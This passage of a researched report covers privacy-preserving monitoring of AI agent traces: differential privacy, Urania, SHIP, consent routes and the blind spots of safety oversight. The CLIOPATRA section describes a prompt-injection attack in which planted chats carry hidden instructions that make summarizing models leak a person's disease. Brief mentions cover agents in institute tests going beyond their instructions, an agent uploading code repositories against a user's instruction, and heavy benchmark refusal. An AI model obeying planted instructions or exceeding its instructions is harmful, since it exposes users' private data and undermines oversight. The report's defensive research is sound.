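Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company knows which requests belong to the same session. API customers write their own agents, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of their requests belong together. Software could match some requests by the earlier steps they repeat, but that would probably fail whenever an agent shortened its history or passed part of the job to a subagent.

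For this reason, the study treated each tool call separately. The classifier could use the instructions and the conversation up to that call, but not anything after it. If the sample included step 6, where Pell's agent searched the address book, the classifier's input would include two people named Marsh but not the email to the wrong one. If the sample included step 7, the input would probably contain all the evidence of the mistake, but the study's questions were about risk, autonomy and oversight, not whether the agent had chosen the right person.

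Sampling calls instead of runs also gives long runs more weight. A coding run with 300 calls contributes 50 times as many calls as Pell's errand, which needed six. The 80% and 73% figures are therefore shares of tool calls, and the shares of agents or customers could be quite different.

### What nobody could check

Anthropic tested its classifiers on internal data where possible, but privacy limits prevented its researchers from reading customers' traces. In the internal tests, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

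The figure for irreversible actions is particularly sensitive to classifier errors because it is so small, about 8,000 calls in the sample. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1 in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of those calls would be false cases, more than half the total. Missed irreversible actions would make the figure too low. Nobody can tell which error is larger without reading a sample of the customers' traces.

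The researchers also could not tell whether an action had real consequences. Some of the riskiest clusters involved stealing API keys, but Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. It also could not determine whether the agents' financial trades took place. A customer's employees might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it. The software dropped small clusters, so the results leave out tasks that only a few customers give to agents.

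### The larger study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

The study measured success by combining a classifier's judgment with evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. By this measure, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Novices also gave up more often when something went wrong.

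Researchers could check some of the classifications without reading the sessions. Claude Code automatically records whether lines of code change, and it recorded changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labeled as writing or changing code. Such checks work only where the software records an independent fact. The records cannot show whether the code was useful, and for an errand like Pell's, there is no test of whether the recipient was the right one. If Pell had thanked the agent after reading its report, her thanks would have counted as evidence of success.

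### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so nobody can calculate how much a summary might reveal. Differential privacy provides a calculable limit. It applies to a randomized procedure M that takes a dataset and publishes a result. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

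Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D includes Pell's trace and D′ is the same dataset without it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with her trace as without it, or the reverse. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether her trace was included or what it contained. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which gives very weak protection. The term δ allows a small probability, often set around 1 in 100,000, that the limit fails.

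A common way to meet this standard is to add random noise to a count. One trace can change the number of traces in a category by at most 1, so it is enough to use noise with a standard deviation of √2 / ε from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

What counts as a record matters as much as ε. If each record is one trace, the guarantee covers the effect of adding or removing one trace. Someone with 30 traces gets a weaker guarantee, because the effective ε for all of them together can be 30 times as large. With ε = 0.1 per trace, adding or removing all 30 can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e³, or about 20. User-level privacy covers the effect of adding or removing everything from one user. Analysts can achieve it by limiting how many traces each user contributes and adding enough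 noise to cover them all.

Neither version fully protects the people in an agent's tool outputs. A per-trace guarantee covers all 212 customers in Pell's trace, because removing the trace removes all of them. But one customer's name might appear in hundreds of traces from a dozen of Aldgate's employees. User-level privacy would protect each employee, but not the customer. To give her the same protection, the software would first have to find every trace that mentions her.

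Differential privacy applies only to what the analyst publishes. The provider still has to store the original traces and run software on them, so differential privacy does not address a customer's objection to the provider holding the data.

### A private version of the pipeline

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system similar to Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. It works as follows:

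1. A model summarizes each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means adds noise while it calculates the cluster centers. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest center but does not publish the assignments.
3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
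5. A model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step never receives a conversation or a summary of one. If someone hides an instruction in a conversation, the instruction can only affect which listed keywords that conversation contributes. The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for the centers, the sizes and the keyword counts. The keyword list needs its own protection, so the analyst must either build it privately, which uses more of the total, or take it from public data.

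This protection removes a lot of detail. At the loosest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the private summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. At the strictest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300, mainly because the clustering step produced fewer usable centers as the noise increased. A small tightening from the loosest setting reduced coverage to 46%, although the number of summaries fell by only 11%. The system may therefore lose some kinds of conversation much sooner than others, but the experiment could not show which.

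Even the strictest setting was not very strict in formal terms. Its total ε, including the keyword list, was 5, which allows a factor of about 148. The guarantee also covered only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues left user-level privacy for future work.

Google has used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) used it to analyze the prompts people wrote when asking a model to create or edit images. These prompts often concern users' families, so it helps that Urania does not depend on a model removing every private detail.

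In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), analysts instead write down their questions first. The software identifies the attributes those questions require, sorts each conversation into categories, and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. Analysts can then use the table to study how attributes relate, such as which tools agents use for which tasks. On WildChat, answers to factual questions based on the table were correct an average of 12.7 percentage points more often than those from the best earlier private method. The method still had difficulty with long sequences in which the topic keeps changing, which could be a weakness for agent traces.

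| System | What analysts see | Main protection | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, now Anthropic Insights | Descriptions of groups, with counts | Instructions to models, minimum group sizes, an audit | None |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Counts under preset labels | Redaction and groups of at least 100 users | None |
| Urania | Descriptions based on noisy keyword counts | Random noise | For one conversation |
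| SHIP | An artificial table with similar statistics | Random noise | For one record |

### Extracting private facts from summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could make a system like Clio reveal one person's private information. The test used a local copy built from Clio's published prompts, not Anthropic's own system. The target was a fictional user who had asked a chatbot about an illness. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

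The copy published only clusters with at least 50 chats. The attack worked in three steps:

1. The attacker submits 49 chats that resemble the target's probable question, so that the software will group them with it.
2. Each chat contains hidden instructions. One tells the facet-extracting model to copy the text unchanged, and another tells the summarizing model to include any medical history in the cluster.
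3. If the target's chat joins the cluster, it becomes the fiftieth, and the system publishes a summary that may name the disease. If it does not join, the cluster is too small and the system drops it.

The minimum group size therefore helps the attacker, because a published summary is a sign that the target's chat is in the cluster.

When the copy used Claude models and 1,000 chats, the attacker identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. In a stricter version, the attacker answered only when a summary matched the target and named a disease. It answered for 17% of targets, and every answer was correct. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker could answer for 65% of targets and was right 98% of the time.

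The attack became less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the stricter version worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Real studies are larger still, but a 2% success rate is a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone, particularly as the attacker can be confident in the answers.

In a test on coding requests, which are closer to agent traces, the attacker recovered the API key from 56 of 100 chats. These chats asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the attack easier.

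Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's audit by giving an auditing model 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease. The model flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, often because they contained no names or locations.

They also attacked a version of Urania. With Claude models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. Both ε values are far too high to guarantee much privacy, but the noise still helped. With Qwen models at ε = 50, however, all of the attacker's answers were still correct.

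### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but considers the attack impractical against its real system. It says it publishes a study's time window only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's timing or question. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass human review. In the 2026 pilot, staff read every cluster description before releasing it.

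Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test planted conversations. Outside researchers who design a study, or people they know, could learn its details in advance. Attackers who run many automated accounts might also be able to submit enough conversations.

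Random sampling is probably Anthropic's strongest defense. If a study used 1 conversation in 100, the attacker would need to plant about 4,900 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included, so an attack on a chosen person is unlikely to succeed. Sampling protects less well against someone who targets thousands of people and needs only a few successes, although nobody has tested that kind of attack.

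Attackers might also find it easier to plant text in agent traces than in a chatbot's data. They need an account to plant text in the chatbot's data, but an agent reads web pages and emails that other people write, so someone at Rennick could put instructions for the summarizing model in an ordinary message to Pell. The published experiments covered only chats, so it is unclear how well this would work.

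### Why rare failures disappear

Suppose an agent confuses two people with similar names once in every 200,000 sessions. A study of a million sessions would contain five cases on average. If the software drops groups smaller than 20, it will almost certainly drop these, because the chance of the study containing 20 or more is about 1 in 3 million. To have a 95% chance of reaching 20, the study would need about 5.6 million sessions, and the software would have to put all the cases in the same group.

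Differential privacy also hides small categories, by adding random noise to their counts. At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 14, nearly three times a true count of five. The published number for that category would usually fall between −25 and 35, with a 30% chance of being below zero. A category with no cases would have a 30% chance of showing more than five.

| How often it happens | Cases in a million sessions | Minimum group of 20 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
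|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Kept | About 0.14% of the count |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Kept if the software groups the cases together | About 14% of the count |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | Dropped | Nearly three times the count |

Weaker privacy would help if the analyst wanted only one count. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so five cases would usually stand out from zero. But an analyst looking for unknown problems has to check many categories. Among 10,000 empty categories, noise alone would push about 34 counts above five.

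Private systems therefore report a category that nobody listed in advance only if its noisy count passes a high threshold. Under the formula Chen and colleagues use, the threshold is 61 when the noise has a standard deviation of 14 and δ is 1 in 100,000. A category with five real cases would pass about once in 30,000 attempts. Their system partly compensates by having a language model suggest likely categories from general knowledge. This helps with failures someone could have imagined, but the counts for those categories are still noisy.

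With enough sessions, neither the group minimum nor the noise is a problem. In 200 million sessions, the mistake would occur about 1,000 times, and noise of 14 would hardly matter. But more data does not correct a classifier's errors. If a classifier wrongly reported the mistake in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, a million sessions would produce about 100 false alarms and at most five real cases. 200 million sessions would produce about 20,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real cases, which is the same proportion. Someone would still have to open the traces to tell the real cases from the false alarms.

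## User consent and opt-in sharing of traces

A provider that needs to read real traces can ask users to share them. If Pell agrees, the provider gets the whole record of her errand, including the step where the agent found two people named Marsh. But she can't consent for the Marshes, the 212 customers or Aldgate. Users who agree to share may also have different problems from those who refuse.

People share traces by choice in five main ways. The Claude rows below reflect Anthropic's pages from March and May 2026. OpenAI's page is undated but lists models from mid-2026.

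| Route | Who decides | What the recipient gets | Retention | Who can read it | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting, as on personal Claude accounts | The account holder | New and resumed chats and coding sessions | Five years | Anthropic's software, and staff in limited cases | Turning the setting off stops future use |
| Feedback report, as in Claude Code | The person using the agent | The whole session | Five years | Anthropic's staff | No stated method |
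| An organization's agreement, as on OpenAI's API | The organization's owner | All inputs and outputs from chosen projects | No stated period | OpenAI | Turning it off stops further sharing |
| Donation to researchers | The participant | Whatever the study asks for | Set by the study | The study team and its partners | Usually possible until the team publishes |
| Publication | Whoever posts the trace | Whatever they post | Indefinite | Anyone | Deleting the original leaves other people's copies |

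### Training settings and their defaults

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic changed the terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code used through those plans. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users now decide whether the company may train models on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Allowing this also extends retention from 30 days to five years. Existing users had until October 8 to choose, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

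Anthropic presented its change to Claude's data policy as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on users' data only if they turned the setting on. *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a note from the law firm Goldfarb, also describes training as the default. Anthropic did ask every existing user, but those who accepted the pop-up without changing anything agreed to training.

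The new terms cover resumed sessions. If Pell had a personal account and reopened an old session that contained the customer table, the terms would apply to that session.

Whether emails could be used for training would also depend on how the agent reached her inbox. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) excludes raw content from connectors, such as Google Drive and MCP servers, unless someone copies it into the conversation. It includes data collected through Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. Paul Marsh's emails could therefore become training data if the agent read them in a browser, but not if it only fetched them through a connector. Marsh has no say in which method Pell uses. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguards models, whatever the user's setting.

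OpenAI trains on individuals' content unless they opt out, according to the March 13, 2026 version of its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out affects only new conversations. An undated help page with the same title applies the rule to Codex and adds that Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments. A developer who opts out in ChatGPT's settings therefore has to check the Codex settings as well.

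GitHub made a similar change to Copilot, its coding assistant, in 2026. Since April 24, it has trained on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data includes prompts, suggestions, file names and the code around the cursor. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest," but it may train on code from them that Copilot processes while the user is working. It may share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model providers.

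Cursor asks individuals to choose a Privacy Mode setting at sign-up. If they turn Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editor actions and train on them, according to the June 2026 version of its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use Privacy Overview* (2026) shows that these terms were still in place on September 9. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default and administrators can enforce it, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

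| Service for individuals | Date of terms | Training unless the user acts? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | August 2025 | Yes, on Goldfarb's reading | Turn it off, which also cuts Claude Code retention to 30 days |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Undated, 2026 | Yes | Opt out for new conversations |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | April 2026 | Yes | Opt out, which stops collection from then on |
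| Cursor | June 2026 | The user chooses at sign-up | Turn on Privacy Mode |
| JetBrains, non-commercial license | Undated | Yes | Opt out in the product |
| Zed | Undated, after June 2026 | No | Opt in for open-source projects |

The JetBrains row comes from the company's *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice*. JetBrains generally asks for explicit consent, but makes an exception for individuals who use its programming tools without paying. Zed's *AI Privacy* describes the strictest default in the table. The code editor collects training data for its edit predictions only if the user opts in, the project is open source and the user has not excluded the file. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub treat business customers differently and do not train on their data by default.

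### Settings that cover less than users expect

Cursor's Privacy Mode does not apply to the stored transcripts of Cursor's cloud agents, according to the forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, though a user who turns it on might assume it covers everything Cursor makes. It also does not settle how data is handled in Grok Bot, a personal agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August 2026. Asked whether Privacy Mode prevents training on Grok Bot data, Cursor answers that the bot has "its own data flows."

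Companies can also release products before publishing data terms for them. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Cursor turned on Origin, its code-hosting service, by default for paid plans without publishing such terms. SpaceX was acquiring Cursor at about that time. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry in the weeks before Grok Bot's launch. People who had agreed to share data with Cursor when it was independent had not necessarily agreed to share it with SpaceX.

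In July 2026, a researcher called Cereblab found that SpaceX's coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories. According to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), Cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files, but it still uploaded the repository with its full history, including passwords deleted months earlier. The company pointed users to a privacy command, but Cereblab found that a different switch, which the company controlled, had stopped the uploads. Elon Musk promised to delete everything uploaded before the fix. Huxiu's *xAI 旗下 Grok CLI 被曝默认静默上传用户完整代码仓库，引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the company did not notify people who had installed the program. These users could not have consented, because nobody had told them about the upload.

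### Feedback buttons

Rating an agent's work has different consequences in different products. In Claude Code, as of May 2026, answering "How is Claude doing this session?" sends only the rating. In the Claude app, a thumbs up or down lets Anthropic store the whole conversation, separated from the user's ID, for up to five years and possibly train on it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out of training. In Zed, rating a response shares the conversation with Zed, which does not store unrated conversations.

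This confuses even developers. When the rating question appeared in Claude Code in 2025, a writer at Key Discussions worried that pressing a single key might give up the privacy of the whole session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it does not.

Claude Code's separate request to look at the transcript is clearer, because it covers one session and Claude Code uploads nothing unless the user selects "Yes." But the upload includes the raw log and the transcripts of any subagents, which the user may never have opened. If Pell selected "Yes," Anthropic would receive the customer table and probably the mail password.

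Companies can also change how long they keep feedback. According to an older version of Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic kept feedback transcripts for only 30 days because of their "potentially sensitive nature" and did not train generative models on them. By May 2026 the period was five years, although the transcripts are presumably just as sensitive.

### Agreements made by an organization

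Companies that use OpenAI's API can choose to share their traffic with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, sharing is off by default, and only an organization's owner can turn it on, for all projects or selected ones. Customers with zero data retention can't opt in. Some customers receive free usage in return for sharing, up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. The free tokens don't cover tool use, so they are probably less attractive to companies that run agents.

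An owner who opts in confirms that the organization has the permissions OpenAI needs. OpenAI also asks customers not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. Aldgate could hardly follow that instruction for an agent with access to its inbox, because nobody knows what a search will return until the agent runs it. Aldgate would have to limit sharing to a project with no personal or confidential data, such as one that tests the agent on invented suppliers.

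Anthropic has a similar arrangement, the Development Partner Program. An organization's administrator can join it to let Anthropic train on the organization's Claude Code sessions. As of May 2026, the program was open only to customers of Anthropic's own API.

### Donation and publication

People can also give traces to researchers who did not build the agent. *Public AI Data Flywheel* describes a chatbot service where ordinary use contributes only aggregate data. Users who turn on "Researcher Access" let approved research partners work with their chats without seeing their account information. Users who want neither kind of sharing can use temporary chats or delete their chats.

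Anthropic's interview studies show how such choices can become more detailed. For interviews in December 2025, Anthropic could keep responses for up to five years and use them to improve its models. Li's agent later identified six scientists' publications in these interviews. For sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may publish de-identified responses according to choices participants make during the session, so they can decide about publication knowing what they have said.

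A developer who shares coding sessions can read, edit or withhold every file before releasing it, but once others have downloaded a trace, she can't recall it or predict what future software will infer from it.

### Testing each route against the rules for consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and the person must express it through a clear action. Withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A user who merely leaves a training setting on has not given valid consent either, for the same reason. For users in Europe, GitHub relies on legitimate interests rather than consent.

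Even users who actively opt in to training give only loosely informed consent when the setting covers agents, because it applies to future sessions and they cannot know what the agents will read. The consent also covers several purposes at once. Anthropic's setting, for example, allows data to be used to improve both models and safeguards, so a user can't opt in to safety research alone.

Sending a feedback report is a more specific form of consent than agreeing to share future sessions, because the session has already ended. That consent is informed only if the user knows that the report includes the whole session. When a company agrees to share traces, the provider has the company's permission, but the company's owner cannot give personal consent for its staff. A well-run donation study can meet all the conditions for valid consent if participants learn what their traces contain and when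 they can no longer withdraw. Users may publish their traces entirely voluntarily, but in practice nobody can reverse publication.

None of these routes obtains consent from the people whose data appears in the tool outputs. Getting consent from all of them is rarely practical. If each of Aldgate's 212 customers independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 12%. It makes more sense to ask only the few people who matter to the analysis, here the two Marshes, and remove everyone else's data. But even asking Paula Marsh would mean telling her about a dispute that is none of her business.

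### Employees and minors

Pell may also lack authority to share Aldgate's half of the trace, including Rennick's prices. Some employers set rules on sharing in advance. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars personal Copilot plans on university code unless the user has turned off training and has approval in writing. *Cursor*, from Britain's environment department, Defra, rules out the coding tool's standard mode for government work. Claude Code lets organizations disable feedback, and customers with zero data retention never see its request to share transcripts.

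Employers can also pressure staff to share their traces. GitHub trained models on interaction data from Microsoft employees and planned to add data from its own employees. GitHub says this data raised the share of suggestions that users accept in several programming languages, but it did not mention in its announcement whether the employees could decline. Employees who decline should face no penalty, and managers should not learn who declined.

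If an online service relies on a child's consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorization for children under 16. Each country can lower that age to as little as 13, which is the age Britain uses. According to heise online's *Only with opt-out*, GitHub's 2026 change does not affect students and teachers who have Copilot Pro for free. That exemption depends on the plan, not on age. Neither rule helps a child who never used the agent, such as a pupil listed in a teacher's spreadsheet.

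### Withdrawing a trace after training

Withdrawing consent mostly affects future collection and training. GitHub stops collecting data from that point on, and Anthropic keeps a deleted conversation out of future training. Neither company offers to remove a trace's influence from a model it has already trained, and a company is unlikely to retrain a large model because one user withdrew consent. Regulators have occasionally required more. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled them.

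Deleting a single session can be difficult even before it is used for training. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found in January 2026 that consumers could not delete individual Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI transcripts from the companies' servers. Someone whose agent had opened a medical record could only close the account, or turn training off and wait for the retention period to end. By May, Anthropic let users delete individual sessions of Claude Code on the web, but its documentation did not describe this option for sessions run on a user's own machine.

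### How many people share, and who they are

There is little public evidence on agent traces. Willison (2025) noted in May 2025 that, according to Cursor, 50% of its users had Privacy Mode on. This figure may include teams whose administrators chose the setting for them, so it doesn't show that half of individual users chose privacy. It also doesn't show that the other half wanted to share. Martisiute (2026), who writes about privacy settings, admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that she allowed training by accident.

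Studies in other fields give some idea of what to expect. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Nearly three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses under which the network would share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment. The students had little at stake, but their clicking "agree" was poor evidence that they understood the terms.

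A medical trial measured how the consent default changes who takes part. In *Recruiting patients to medical research* (2005), Junghans, Feder and colleagues randomly divided 510 patients with angina into two groups. They contacted one group unless patients opted out, and the other only if patients opted in. Half of the opt-out group joined the study, compared with 38% of the opt-in group. The patients who opted in also had fewer risk factors and less treatment, so studying them alone would have made angina patients look healthier than they are. Similarly, people who opt in to sharing traces might be more skilled than average or do less sensitive work.

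Feedback reports also give a biased sample of sessions. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of sessions, and users report 5% of those sessions but only 0.5% of the others. About 17% of the reported sessions will then contain mistakes. Yet Pell would not have sent a report, because the agent told her it had sent the offer to Marsh. Researchers can use reports to study failures that users notice, but not to measure how often agents fail or to find the failures that users miss.

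### Better ways to ask

Several products already have parts of a better system. After a session, the agent could show Pell what it had read, grouped by source, and let her remove the customer table and the configuration file. Software on her laptop could redact the rest. Aldgate's policy could block traces that include contracts. Pell would then approve one upload for one stated purpose, with a deletion date and a receipt that she could use to withdraw it. If the provider also waited 30 days before training on the trace, she would have time to withdraw it first.

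A preview of a trace helps only if users can understand it, so it should summarize long outputs, for example as "customer table: 212 people, some health notes." Software that offers to send only a few steps, such as steps 6 and 7, would leave the user even less to review, but it could omit an earlier step that caused the mistake.

Providers should also make some requests for traces at random, not only after a complaint, to reach users who believe that everything went well. A provider could estimate how shared and refused sessions differ by comparing their length and type, without reading the refused traces.

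Paid panels give researchers more control over who takes part. A lab could recruit a mix of office workers and pay them to use an agent with invented mailboxes, so that no real customer appears in the traces. It could also create a deliberate ambiguity, such as two people named Marsh in the address book. But a panel mainly tests situations its designers thought of, and participants may be more careful when they know a researcher is watching. Payment should be modest enough that people feel able to refuse.

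Data Leverage suggests that users pool redacted transcripts and bargain with AI companies as a group. Coding sessions are valuable because they record both the attempt and whether it worked, so a group that pools them might get better terms than a single user. The group would still have to work out how to redact the transcripts. Data Leverage points out that no filter can remove a person's way of solving problems, which may be what a company most wants to train on.

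### Opt-in or opt-out

The argument for opt-out sharing is that it collects more sessions, which makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose a million sessions contain about five cases of a rare failure, such as confusing two similar names. If users share 5% of sessions, the provider has a 22% chance of receiving at least one case, compared with 99% if they share 90%. An opt-out system also tends to include people who never open their settings, who may be the least likely to notice an agent's mistakes.

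Broad coverage matters most for training and for measuring failure rates, which both need large, representative samples. A provider can measure many of those rates through aggregate analysis, without anyone reading a trace. An engineer who wants to understand a particular failure needs only a few good traces, and can ask users for them. Opt-out sharing collects the most data from people who are least aware of it, including customers whose data appears in tool outputs and who have no setting to change.

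Opt-in is therefore the better default when people read whole traces, with random requests to reduce the bias. Providers would still miss rare failures if the only users who saw them refuse to share or are never asked. Pell would probably share steps 6 and 7 if someone asked her and Aldgate allowed it, since the record shows that the agent, not Pell, chose Paula Marsh.

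## What safety researchers cannot see, and partial substitutes

Each restriction on traces removes a particular part of the record and so hides particular kinds of failure. A failure stays hidden if nobody stored the session, if the provider cannot tell which requests belong together, or if software replaced a name that would have revealed it. Researchers who know which part is missing can work out which failures they could have missed when an analysis finds none, and can sometimes quantify that gap.

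### Which failures each restriction hides

In the table, the provider runs the model for many customers, the customer deploys the agent, and the outside researcher works for neither.

| Restriction | Failures it hides | Provider | Customer | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider discards content after answering | Slow failures, and failures spread over several sessions | Sees each request once | Sees whole runs if its own software saved them | Sees nothing unless the customer shares |
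| The provider cannot link API calls into runs | How a run unfolded | Sees separate calls | Can link its own calls | Sees statistics about calls, if the provider publishes them |
| Nobody at the provider reads content | New kinds of failure | Sees alerts in categories it already has | Can read its own traces | Sees counts of known failures at most |
| Software redacts the trace | Errors about identity, such as confusing the two Marshes | Unaffected while it holds the original | Keeps the original | Sees placeholders |
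| The customer runs the model on its own machines | Everything, from the developer's point of view | The developer sees nothing | Sees whatever it logs | Sees nothing unless the customer shares |

When a failure develops over several sessions, each session can look normal on its own. Suppose Pell's agent had saved a note to its memory listing Paula Marsh's address as the contact for Rennick, and a month later a colleague asked the agent to send Rennick the signed settlement. The agent would follow the note and send it to Marsh. The second session would contain no ambiguous search, so a reader would need both sessions to find the cause.

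Unlinked calls mainly hide what happened next, such as whether the agent noticed its mistake, undid it or hid it from the user.

A log can also lack a fact that changes its meaning. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of *Agents' Last Exam*, a test made up of long tasks. The system switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the response. Anyone who kept only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

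### Why no single observer has enough

A provider has many sessions to analyze but can still miss rare errors. If an agent confuses two similar names once in 200,000 sessions, a provider with a million sessions has about five cases. Its software has no category for this error, and the analysis drops groups that small.

Aldgate, the customer, can read every step of Pell's errand and ask her what she meant. But if it runs 2,000 sessions a month, it will see this mistake less than once every eight years on average. Aldgate would probably treat the email as a freak accident, and so would the next company it happened to.

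Outside researchers are the freest to publish but have access to the fewest traces. They have complete traces of their own tests, but these help only if someone looks at them in time. When the UK AI Security Institute tested agents with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off, some agents went beyond their instructions even where they could have finished the task as intended. Scientific American reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the evaluation in real time.

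### How large the unseen part could be

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions but can read only 600,000 of them, in which it finds 30 failures. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.003%, if none of the unread sessions failed, to about 40%, if all of them did. Studying the readable sessions more carefully cannot narrow this range without an assumption about the unread ones.

A useful estimate therefore needs a limit on how different the unread sessions are. Let r be the failure rate in the readable sessions, s the share that is readable, and k the largest factor by which unread sessions might fail more often. Then:

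overall rate ≤ r × [s + (1 − s) × k]

Here r is 30 / 600,000, or 0.005%, and s is 0.6. If unread sessions fail at most five times as often as read ones, the overall rate is at most 0.005% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 5) = 0.013%.

| Unread sessions fail at most | Highest overall rate | Failures in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| As often as readable ones | 0.005% | 50 |
| Twice as often | 0.007% | 70 |
| Five times as often | 0.013% | 130 |
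| 20 times as often | 0.043% | 430 |
| 100 times as often | 0.203% | 2,030 |
| No assumption | About 40% | 400,030 |

The whole argument now depends on k, and the readable sessions contain no evidence about it. The unread 40% are not a random sample, since many would belong to banks, hospitals and law firms with zero data retention (ZDR). Their agents may do riskier work or work under closer supervision, so k could be above or below one. A provider could roughly estimate k by looking at similar firms whose traffic it can read, or by asking a few ZDR customers to run the same classifier and report only the counts.

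The failure rate can be above zero even if researchers find no failures. If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n sessions without a failure, researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 600,000 sessions the limit is 1 in 200,000, which would only just rule out the invented confusion of names.

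The rule assumes that the reader recognizes every failure. If a classifier catches only one in four, the limit rises from 3/n to 12/n. The rule also applies only to sessions like the ones that were read. If no failures are found in 600,000 sessions, but the other 400,000 might fail five times as often, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.0013%, not 0.0005%.

### What the companies' own reports cover

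Developers publish risk reports, which assess how dangerous their models are, and system cards, which describe tests of new models. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests." If that is right, Anthropic cannot reliably detect such attacks by customers whose requests it discards, and outsiders can learn little about those customers from a report that it detected few attacks.

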